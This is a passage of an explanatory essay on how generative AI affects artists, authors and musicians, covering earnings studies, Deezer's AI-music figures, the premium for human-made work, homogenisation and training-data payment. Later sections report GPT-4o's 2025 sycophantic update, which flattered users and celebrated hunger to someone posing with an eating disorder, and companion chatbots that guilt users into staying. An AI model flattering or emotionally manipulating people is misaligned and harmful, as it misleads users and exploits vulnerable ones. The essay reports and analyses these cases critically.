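Some illustrators kept making art but changed what they drew in response to competition from AI. The 15% whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI pictures began to draw characters from a wider range of series. Those whose usual tags, such as "black hair", were most popular with AI users began to avoid those tags.

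The 10.1% figure is probably too low if comic artists were also losing viewers, because the study compares illustrators with them. It is too high if some illustrators moved their work to another website. Pixiv identifies AI posts mainly by asking uploaders, with a detector as a check. Someone who hid their use of AI would count as a human artist, and probably a very productive one, which would also make the fall look smaller. The study also measures uploads and bookmarks, not income.

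Upload data don't measure how much care went into each picture. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 219 professional and student artists each made two illustrations for passages from novels. They found that generative AI could lower the quality of the finished work, and linked this to a smaller return on effort. If a program gives an illustrator a passable picture in a minute, spending three more hours on it improves it less than three hours would improve a blank page. She may then stop early, even though she could make a better picture.

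### What artists earn

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used American pay records and census surveys from 2017 to 2024 to look for losses across whole occupations. He ranked artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. If AI had cut artists' pay, pay in the highest-ranked occupations should have fallen behind pay in the lowest-ranked after ChatGPT appeared.

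Most estimates of AI's effect on artists' earnings by 2023 were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. But some calculations showed weaker employment growth that year in the occupations more exposed to AI. Working hours also changed more clearly than pay, possibly because artists were trying out more versions of each piece without earning more for it. Artists who used AI did so mainly for ideas and other supporting tasks.

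Average pay can rise simply because the lowest earners leave. Suppose ten illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000, for an average of $55,000. If the three who earn least give up and find other work, the average among the rest is $70,000. Anyone looking only at the average would conclude that illustrators were doing better, although nobody had received a raise and three had lost their careers.

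The ranking is also limited to language models, so it may class an illustrator as fairly safe even though image generators compete with her directly. Because Makridis compared artists with other artists, he couldn't detect a loss that hit all of them equally. A collapse in a small trade such as voice acting can also be hard to see in an average across occupations. Goldberg and Lam cite studies of other labour markets in which the largest early effects were on easily automated coding and writing jobs.

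His results are good evidence against a sudden, general collapse in artists' pay during AI's first year or so. We can infer little from them about 2026, because fewer than a quarter of new e-books on Amazon contained AI text in 2023 and today's systems are much more capable.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Output of established creators | Their income | Newcomers | Audiences |
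|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel, e-books | Rose from 2024 | Not measured | Many, often using AI | Modest gain |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, genre fiction | Not measured for authors without AI | Revenue per human book fell in most genres | Not separated out | Not measured |
| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Fell | Sales of human images fell | Surge of sellers using AI | More variety and more purchases |
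| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists | Not measured, but bookmarks fell | Not measured | Not measured |
| Makridis, American artists | Not measured | No clear fall by 2023 | Not separated out | Not measured |

The studies clearly disagree only on output. Established authors released more work, while stock artists and illustrators uploaded less. Reimers and Waldfogel note that their result contrasts with the research on images.

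What customers want may explain much of this. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car doesn't care who took it, and because the site charges the same for every image, artists can't compete on price. But someone who has read six novels in a series usually wants the seventh from the same author. AI books on Amazon cost about half as much as human books on average but attracted far fewer readers.

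In late 2022, an image generator could already make a finished illustration in seconds, but it couldn't keep a comic consistent, and language models couldn't yet write a novel that many people would finish. If these limits protected authors and comic artists, the protection may not last. The gap in popularity between AI books and human ones narrowed from 2023 to 2025, and some of the narrowing remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, which suggests that the models had improved.

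If customers' loyalty to particular authors was the main protection, it could last much longer, but it would mostly help people who already have readers. A new novelist has no earlier books to build that loyalty, so to a customer she looks much like an AI author with an invented name. The studies of established creators can't show how new ones are doing. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors who had started by 2022, and Kim and colleagues followed artists who were active on Pixiv before the image generator arrived. Both would miss a fall in the number of young people who try to write or draw for a living, where Carvalho expects the damage to begin.

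## Whether audiences will pay for human-made work

The premium for human origin is the extra amount an audience will pay for a work because a person made it. Some people might choose a new novelist's book over an AI one for this reason, even though she has no loyal readers yet. The premium will matter most if AI work becomes as good as human work.

### What the extra money is for

Suppose a woman would pay $300 for a painter's portrait of her dog. She would pay $50 for the best AI picture available today, and $120 for an AI picture that looked exactly like the painting. Of the $250 that separates the painting from today's AI picture, $70 is for quality, and she will stop paying it once AI catches up. The other $180 is the premium for human origin. (Buyers in the quality-ceiling model had no such premium, because they cared only about quality.)

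She might pay the $180 because she values the twenty hours of work the painter put into the portrait, feels a bond with him, or wants to help him make a living. The portrait may also bring her status, since her friends could all have an AI picture by this evening but can't have this one. For a concert, she might also pay to be in the room with the musicians, which a recording can't offer.

Some people put humans first without pointing to any ability that AI lacks, and the essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that this is acceptable. People who think this way have no reason to change their minds when AI improves.

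### Uploads and streams on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has been counting AI music since January 2025 with software that detects the faint traces music generators leave in the sound. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads when the count began, and the share has since grown fivefold.

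| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | About 10% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at the peak | 1–3% |

According to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, 85% of plays of AI tracks came from bots and other automated playback, which fraudsters use to collect royalties. One man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to taking more than $8 million this way. The 85% is Deezer's upper figure for 2025. CelebrityAccess reports that only 8% of streams across the whole catalogue were fraudulent. If AI tracks receive 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music makes up 0.3% of all streams.

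AI music's small share of streams on Deezer is not clear evidence that listeners reject it, because Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. It had done this to more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer gives this removal as the reason for the small share in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Listeners can still search for AI songs, and few do, but they seldom search for unknown human musicians either.

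Comparing uploads with streams is also misleading because uploads are all new, while many streams are of old songs. Suppose this year's releases receive 10% of streams. If half of those releases were AI-generated and listeners had no preference between AI and human-made songs, this year's AI songs would receive only 5% of streams.

AI songs can find an audience when platforms don't restrict them. In November 2025, the AI country song "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust topped a Billboard chart for digital songs, according to DW. The chart counts paid downloads, so people spent money on the song, although topping the chart takes far fewer buyers than it did before streaming. A better test would be for Deezer to recommend AI songs to a random group of listeners, label the songs for half of them, and compare how often each half skips them.

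Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, and Billboard uses it to identify AI songs in the charts. Deezer therefore benefits if people believe that AI music is common, mostly fraudulent and impossible to recognise by ear. The Insider's *44% новых треков на стриминговом сервисе Deezer созданы искусственным интеллектом* describes the company as trying to turn its detection and labelling into a marketing advantage. Both the figures and the evidence that the software is accurate come from Deezer itself, though the figures may still be right.

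### What listeners believe and what they have saved

Deezer has twice paid the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. In the first survey, in October 2025, participants heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were AI-generated rock, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of participants failed.

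The 97% failure rate is less impressive than it sounds, because if participants had to get all three tracks right, 87.5% would have failed by guessing at random. On that scoring, they did worse than chance, so these particular clips may have misled them. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) is more informative. Its listeners did no better than chance when an AI song and a human song were paired at random, but they could tell which was which when the two songs were very similar. People listening casually seldom get to make such a close comparison.

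In the second survey, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups, so the figures don't prove that most of the 74% were wrong.

Listeners also needed only one flagged track to be counted in the 57%, so detector errors could account for some of that figure. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At that rate, up to about 10% of people with 1,000 human tracks would have at least one that the detector mistook for AI. Many listeners would still have saved a real AI track, and it seems likely that a good number of them didn't know it was AI.

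Listeners' stated wishes are clearer. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) adds that 43% said they would skip such a track without hearing it. Respondents were more tolerant of AI as a tool, with 45% accepting their favourite artist using it to produce, mix or master a track.

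None of this shows that listeners would pay for human-made music. A streaming subscriber pays the same whichever songs she plays, so she can't pay more for human-made ones. She can only spend her time differently or change services. According to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*, Deezer planned to add a switch in December 2026 that hides AI songs from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence of demand than the Ipsos survey in which 41% said they wanted it.

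### The same story with two different labels

Researchers can isolate the premium for human-made work by giving everyone the same piece and varying what people are told about who made it. Any average difference in what they pay then comes from the label.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested how much 654 Americans valued a short story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. Abel and Johnson stopped the story in the middle and asked each person how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

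Participants had good reason to answer honestly. Abel and Johnson told them that a price would be drawn at random, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would pay the drawn price and read the ending. Participants who offered less than the ending was worth to them might miss it at a price they would have paid, and those who offered more might have to pay more than it was worth.

The AI label clearly lowered people's opinion of the story, especially of its authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. On a combined score, the average rating under the AI label would fall at about the 39th percentile of ratings under Brown's name. But both groups offered about 18 cents, differing by only 0.2 cents, and the amount of typing they were willing to do differed by less than 2%.

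Afterwards, 37% of participants said they would pay more for a human-written story. Most of them said human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet even these people's offers for the two versions did not differ significantly. This is a good reason to give less weight to surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 73% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work.

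The experiment is the best evidence here on payment, but it tested only some of the reasons people might pay more for human-made work. Participants decided in private, so the choice couldn't bring them status, and they had no contact with Brown beyond a short biography. They were also halfway through the story, when a reader may want the ending whoever wrote it. A study of this size could also have missed a premium of around 10%.

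A trial registered as *Valuing AI Art*, scheduled for June and July 2026, uses a setting closer to an ordinary purchase. Each participant has £12 to bid in auctions for prints and mugs with haiku on them. The highest bidder in a group of four wins and pays the second-highest bid, so again nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. If people bid more for human-made prints but won't pay more to finish a human-written story, the premium may depend on owning something they can keep and show to others.

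### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

Other recent experiments measured opinions instead of payments. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare had 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name above it. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name and 4.52 under Claude's, a difference small enough to be chance. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their study was too small to detect an effect of this size. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments with thousands of participants in which AI labels consistently lowered ratings. Both results are consistent with a small penalty.

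The label had a far greater effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, but some of this link may come from readers assuming that a story they liked must have taken a long time. If perceived effort created enjoyment, people should have enjoyed the story noticeably less under Claude's name, and they did not.

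Comparisons with unlabelled works help to show whether people rate AI work lower or human work higher. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners liked music more when the researchers labelled it as a film soundtrack, but they liked AI-labelled and unlabelled music equally. MIT Sloan describes similar earlier research, in which people who knew the source favoured human work without showing an aversion to AI work. The soundtrack label may have helped partly because people associate it with films they love. Still, if the premium mostly reflects a preference for human work, creators will need a way to show that their work is human, because labelling AI works won't be enough to secure it.

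### If nobody can check who made it

Suppose listeners would pay $10 for an album they know a person made and $2 for one they know AI made. A musician needs $7 per sale to carry on. If half the albums on sale are AI-made and listeners can't tell which, they will pay at most $6, the average value of an album to them. Musicians start to quit, which raises the share of AI albums and pushes the price down towards $2. Listeners would still pay $8 more for an album if they knew a person had made it, but no musician receives that money. Economists call this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars.

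The lemons problem arises when buyers are suspicious. Trusting buyers would keep paying $10, but some of their money would go to people who sell AI albums as human ones. The surveys of playlists suggest many listeners are trusting, and the best evidence about pictures suggests people are most easily misled about works they love.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analysed a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. AI had generated 26 of them. The typical participant got 60% right. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to others and for their own general tendency to call pictures human. This held for both AI and human pictures.

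Among the participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still chose an AI picture as their favourite, and only a fifth of those recognised it as AI. The blog's author had chosen pictures that were hard to classify, so people may be better at recognising ordinary AI images. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a similar pattern in music. Of the listeners who preferred an unlabelled AI version of a calm piece, 94% thought a person had composed it.

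Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people like a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. If the liking comes first, people will mistake AI works for human ones more often as AI improves.

A larger premium for human-made work also gives sellers more reason to lie about using AI. The Decoder cites a Rolling Stone investigation that found leading producers and songwriters use AI generators but keep quiet for fear of a backlash. Detectors can catch some undisclosed AI use. Deezer says its own detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 fully AI-generated tracks, which would be 180 of the 90,000 that arrive each day. But its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect. The traces that detectors look for in fully AI-generated music may also become fainter as generators improve.

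Some of what buyers pay the premium for is much easier to fake than the rest. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, one line naming an invented author was enough to convince readers that someone had worked on the story for hours. A concert is far harder to fake, as is a portrait by a painter whose studio the buyer has visited. The premium may therefore survive for performers and for artists who know their customers, but largely disappear for people who sell recordings, pictures or books to strangers, such as a new novelist on Amazon.

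### If people grow up with AI works

Nearly everyone in these studies grew up with culture that people had made. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in the label's effect between younger and older participants, but even an 18-year-old in their sample was about 16 when ChatGPT appeared, so we can't infer from their result how people who heard nursery rhymes from AI as children will respond.

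So far, wider use of AI hasn't made adults like AI music more. Between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys, the share of people who use AI every day rose 7 points to 25%, while the share of Americans who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points to 37%. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that interest in AI music also fell in surveys by the data company Luminate, although about a third of people were indifferent to it. However, these adults are reacting to a change that children who grow up with AI songs won't experience.

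Attachment to the maker may be the part of the premium that depends most on upbringing. Lanternier says Deezer's listeners replay AI songs they like, but with "much less attachment to AI artists". A child who spends years talking to an AI singer might become as attached to it as her parents were to a band. But human work may stand out more when AI work is everywhere. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments in which people gave an artist who worked with AI more credit if they had first considered art that AI made alone.

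If the premium fades between generations, it will probably fade slowly. Suppose 30% of today's adults will pay it, but only 10% of people who grow up with AI works will. If new adults replace 2% of the population each year, the share willing to pay falls to 22% after twenty years and reaches 10% only after fifty. A musician who is now forty could finish her career before losing most of these customers, but a ten-year-old deciding whether to practise the violin could expect fewer of them during her own career.

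Handmade goods suggest that the premium for human-made work could last. As Abel and Johnson point out, people pay more for them than for machine-made goods that work equally well, and today's buyers have lived with factory products all their lives. But a lasting premium may not support many makers. If one mug buyer in a hundred pays three times the factory price for a handmade mug, potters receive only about 3% of spending on mugs.

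## Evidence on sameness and on designs that hold attention

AI could change what a writer writes even if she keeps all her readers. People who fear this distortion make two testable predictions. They expect works to become more alike, which is called homogenisation, and companies to design products that hold users' attention in ways that harm them.

Steiner's rival radio stations all offered the same kind of programme because they competed for the same listeners. Works made with AI could become alike for a simpler reason: millions of people ask the same few models for help.

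### Better stories that resemble one another

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI. A second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

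Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. The usefulness score included whether a publisher might turn the story into a book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Most of the benefit went to people who had done badly on a creativity test beforehand, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

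Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale of 0 to 100, stories people wrote without AI scored about 90 for similarity to the rest of their group. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases were statistically clear but modest, at about 1% of the score. Later papers sometimes report them as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those percentages are shares of the 8.1-point range among the human-only stories.

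Individual stories can get better while the collection gets worse. Suppose ten writers each think of a different plot that readers would rate 5 out of 9. An AI then suggests the same plot to all ten, a shipwreck with a twist, which readers would rate 6. If they all accept, someone who reads one story gets a better one, but someone who reads all ten gets the same plot ten times. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers as a whole lose variety.

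Other work also suggests that AI makes writing less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each additional human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each additional GPT-4 essay. The studies compared essays by people with essays by AI alone, so they exaggerate the loss of variety when people write with AI's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that AI left the core content the same but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

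### How sameness grows as more people use AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for what happens to variety as AI use spreads. They define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

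H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the average difference between two made with it, and M is the average difference between one made with it and one made without it. The table uses invented values of 0.6 for H, 0.2 for A and 0.7 for M.

| Share of people using AI | Variety of the whole set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

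The first few AI users add a little variety, because their works differ from everyone else's. Once most people use AI, variety depends on how much AI users' works resemble each other. A study of early adopters could therefore find no loss of variety even if a large one was coming.

To measure these quantities, Nguyen and colleagues collected answers to eight tasks, four calling for very short stories and four for scientific hypotheses. When they asked why stars might be vanishing one by one, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three AI answers all involved dark matter, or creatures resembling it, moving across the galaxy.

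Variety fell most steeply when Nguyen and colleagues assumed people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when a person edited an AI draft or an AI polished a person's draft. When AI supplied only ideas and people wrote the final text, variety at full adoption was slightly below the human-only level for stories and above it for hypotheses. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the levels of adoption by mixing answers from these groups, so the study doesn't show how people would choose to use AI.

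Copying also produced the largest gain in quality for the least effort. This counts against the expectation that markets will prevent sameness, because the way of working that looks best to each customer also reduces variety across the whole set the most. Novelists who need to stand out have a reason to avoid copying, but someone who wants a birthday poem doesn't care whether a stranger received a similar one.

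These experiments also compare sets of the same size, whereas AI increases the number of works on sale. A shop with 300 fairly similar pictures may offer more choice than one with 50 very different ones. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, the variety of images rose after AI arrived.

### Whether different prompts or rival models would help

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who wrote about the same setting received AI ideas generated from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, but had the AI generate ideas as ten invented characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Among the 97 stories they analysed, those written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them.

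Their sample was small, and they call the result a proof of concept, but their estimates imply that an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's would be unlikely with these varied ideas. Nguyen and colleagues also found that drawing on five models and a range of characters preserved more variety in most of their settings. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, shared AI can reduce variety to a very low level, while personalised AI can preserve it.

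Competition would supply some of this variety automatically if each company's model had its own habits, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) cast doubt on that. Its best-known example comes from asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers reportedly formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two groups. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) They also tested eleven other topics chosen in advance, such as love and food, and answers about time were among the least varied.

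Their more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* can count answers as similar even when they express different ideas. The paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the paper's threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody had collected human answers to check whether the models' answers were more alike than people's.

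Even so, a customer who switched between these three companies would usually get the same river. Competition hasn't produced much variety in the models' default answers, at least on this topic. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can get more if they ask.

One experiment found the opposite of homogenisation in a network that mixed people and AI. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds in networks of people, of AI systems, or of both. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but lost variety over time. The mixed network began with about as much variety as the human-only one and ended with the most. People and AI may keep supplying each other with ideas that neither would reach alone, which differs from everybody consulting the same model once.

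### Diwali, biryani and sushi

The loss of differences between countries may matter more than sameness within one country. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

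The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians', though both shifts were small.

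The AI's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indian participants mostly ignored this and wrote about their own favourites, but the AI's suggestions changed how they described them. Essays on Diwali written without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those written with AI tended to mention sweets, presents and family gatherings. Participants using AI also described biryani as "rich" and "aromatic" instead of mentioning regional recipes.

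The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, but they come from only 118 people, and one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. The program's difficulty in guessing the writer's country is better evidence because it doesn't have that particular problem. It shows that a model's defaults can change how people write about their own culture, but not that competition is the cause. Competition might even help. Indian participants had to modify the AI's suggestions in more of their texts than Americans did, so an Indian company could win customers with suggestions that need less correcting.

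### After people stop using AI

If sameness came only from copying suggestions, it should disappear when people work alone again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), which followed 61 college students for a week. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. In between, half of them used ChatGPT for tasks such as thinking of new uses for a pen or new features for a product.

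On the seventh day, the ChatGPT group lost nearly all of its advantage in creativity. Thirty days after the experiment, the students did one more task without ChatGPT. The former users' ideas were still more alike than those of students who had never used it during the study, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. The two groups' scores had been almost identical at the start, at 0.35 and 0.36.

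This result is worrying because it suggests that AI can shape what people think of even when they aren't using it. But it comes from about 30 people in each group and a single task about uses for a sponge. The last task was also part of a follow-up survey, so it is harder to rule out that some former users used ChatGPT again. A larger study would need to last for years, with the later tasks supervised, because five days of use is little evidence about someone who has written with AI since primary school.

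### When models learn from other models

AI works also end up on the web, where developers collect material to train the next model. Training models mainly on earlier models' output can cause model collapse. In experiments reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024), successive models first lost rare material and later produced text that made little sense.

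Rare material disappears first because of chance. If one song in 100 is a waltz, and each new model trains only on 100 songs by the previous model, there is about a 37% chance that none of those songs is a waltz. In that case, neither the new model nor its successors can bring the waltz back.

Keeping the human songs largely solves this problem. In the simplest mathematical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), the error grows by the same amount every generation if new output replaces the old data. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level.

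Developers have good reason to keep their old data, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. A milder problem is that old data can't supply new styles, and each company that fills the web with AI text makes new human work harder for the others to find.

### The update that flattered everyone

Evidence about attention is easy to overinterpret. A product may be able to hold people for longer without its maker earning anything from the extra time, and a maker that does profit may not be doing it because of its rivals. To support the case against competition, we need evidence that rivalry led companies to make people worse off.

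The best-documented example began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

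OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers improve a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the new score helped weaken the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

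Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt "slightly" off. But OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time. Three days after the release began, it changed the model's instructions, and the next day it started to restore the old version.

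The episode is good evidence that a company can make a product worse by giving people what they approve of in the moment. It is also some evidence of a commercial incentive, because OpenAI measures "usage patterns", among other things, when it tries out an update. It is not evidence that competition caused the harm, since neither of the company's two statements mentions rivals and a monopolist relying on the same ratings could have made the same mistake.

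Public complaints helped to correct the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked people who had spoken up and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account that followed. OpenAI also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block its release, even if trial users liked it.

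But this correction was unusually easy because the change was sudden and often ridiculous. If ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering every month, no single change would have stood out enough for users to complain about. Ely and Szentes' model has a similar weakness, since buyers catch the badly biased machines but miss the subtly biased ones.

Complaints can also push a company the other way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some of the users who protested may have valued the same qualities that worried the model's critics.

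### Companions that don't want you to leave

The makers of companion chatbots have a more obvious reason to hold users' attention, because they sell companionship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. After more than a third of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

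The researchers then tested such replies in controlled experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, much like the gardener who keeps watching a serial she doesn't much value. This is strong evidence that such replies can keep people in a conversation after they have said goodbye.

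The same experiments offer some evidence that competition could discourage manipulation. Manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may keep someone for another ten minutes but lose them as a customer. One app in the sample, Flourish, didn't use these tactics. A longer study could test whether competition is correcting the problem by tracking whether users actually leave and whether they move to less manipulative apps.

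It is less clear whether companions harm people over time. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, not the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

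### Advertising and video feeds

Advertising now gives OpenAI and Google a reason to lengthen conversations or steer them towards things people can buy. That reason is still weak at OpenAI, because advertising brings in little of its revenue.

The spread of advertising doesn't show whether it has changed the answers. A developer could test this by turning advertisements off for a random group of free users for six months. If the free users who still saw advertisements had longer conversations but were less satisfied with them, that would be good evidence of distortion. Comparing free users with subscribers wouldn't work, because people who pay for ChatGPT probably use it differently anyway. To show that competition was responsible, we would also need evidence that developers adopted such designs in response to their rivals.

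Feeds of AI-made video are the product that most resembles serials designed to hold attention. OpenAI and Meta both thought such feeds worth trying, and their products, Sora and Vibes, show that a company can fill a feed without film-makers. Neither launch is evidence that viewers were worse off than they would have been with human-made clips.

Competition also removed one such product when OpenAI closed Sora to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. The decision had little to do with viewers' welfare. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so it has much less reason to give up a feed that holds people's attention.

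## Paying the creators whose work trains AI models

AI developers need new human work to teach their models new styles, but each would rather let its rivals pay for it. So whether creators get paid depends largely on which uses of their work the law lets them refuse. Under free use, a developer may train on any work it can lawfully obtain, and owes the creator nothing beyond the price of a copy. Under individual rights, each creator can refuse or name a price. Under collective bargaining, one body negotiates for many creators and divides the money among them.

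Supporters of free use say that people have always learned from books without paying extra for what they learn, and that training a good model requires far more works than anyone could license one at a time. Spending an hour negotiating over each of the 482,000 books in the largest American copyright settlement would take one person, working full time, about 230 years. Supporters of individual rights reply that people won't spend years on work that a company can take for nothing. Collective bargaining avoids these separate negotiations, but creators have to trust the body that bargains for them.

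### Why two judges disagreed about harm

In the United States, the argument is mostly about fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's consent. Judges consider why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they took, and whether the copying hurts the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which counts in its favour.

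Two federal judges in California ruled on training AI with books in the same week of June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup called the training of Claude "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to keep more than 7 million pirated copies in a central library. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about what counts as harm to the market.

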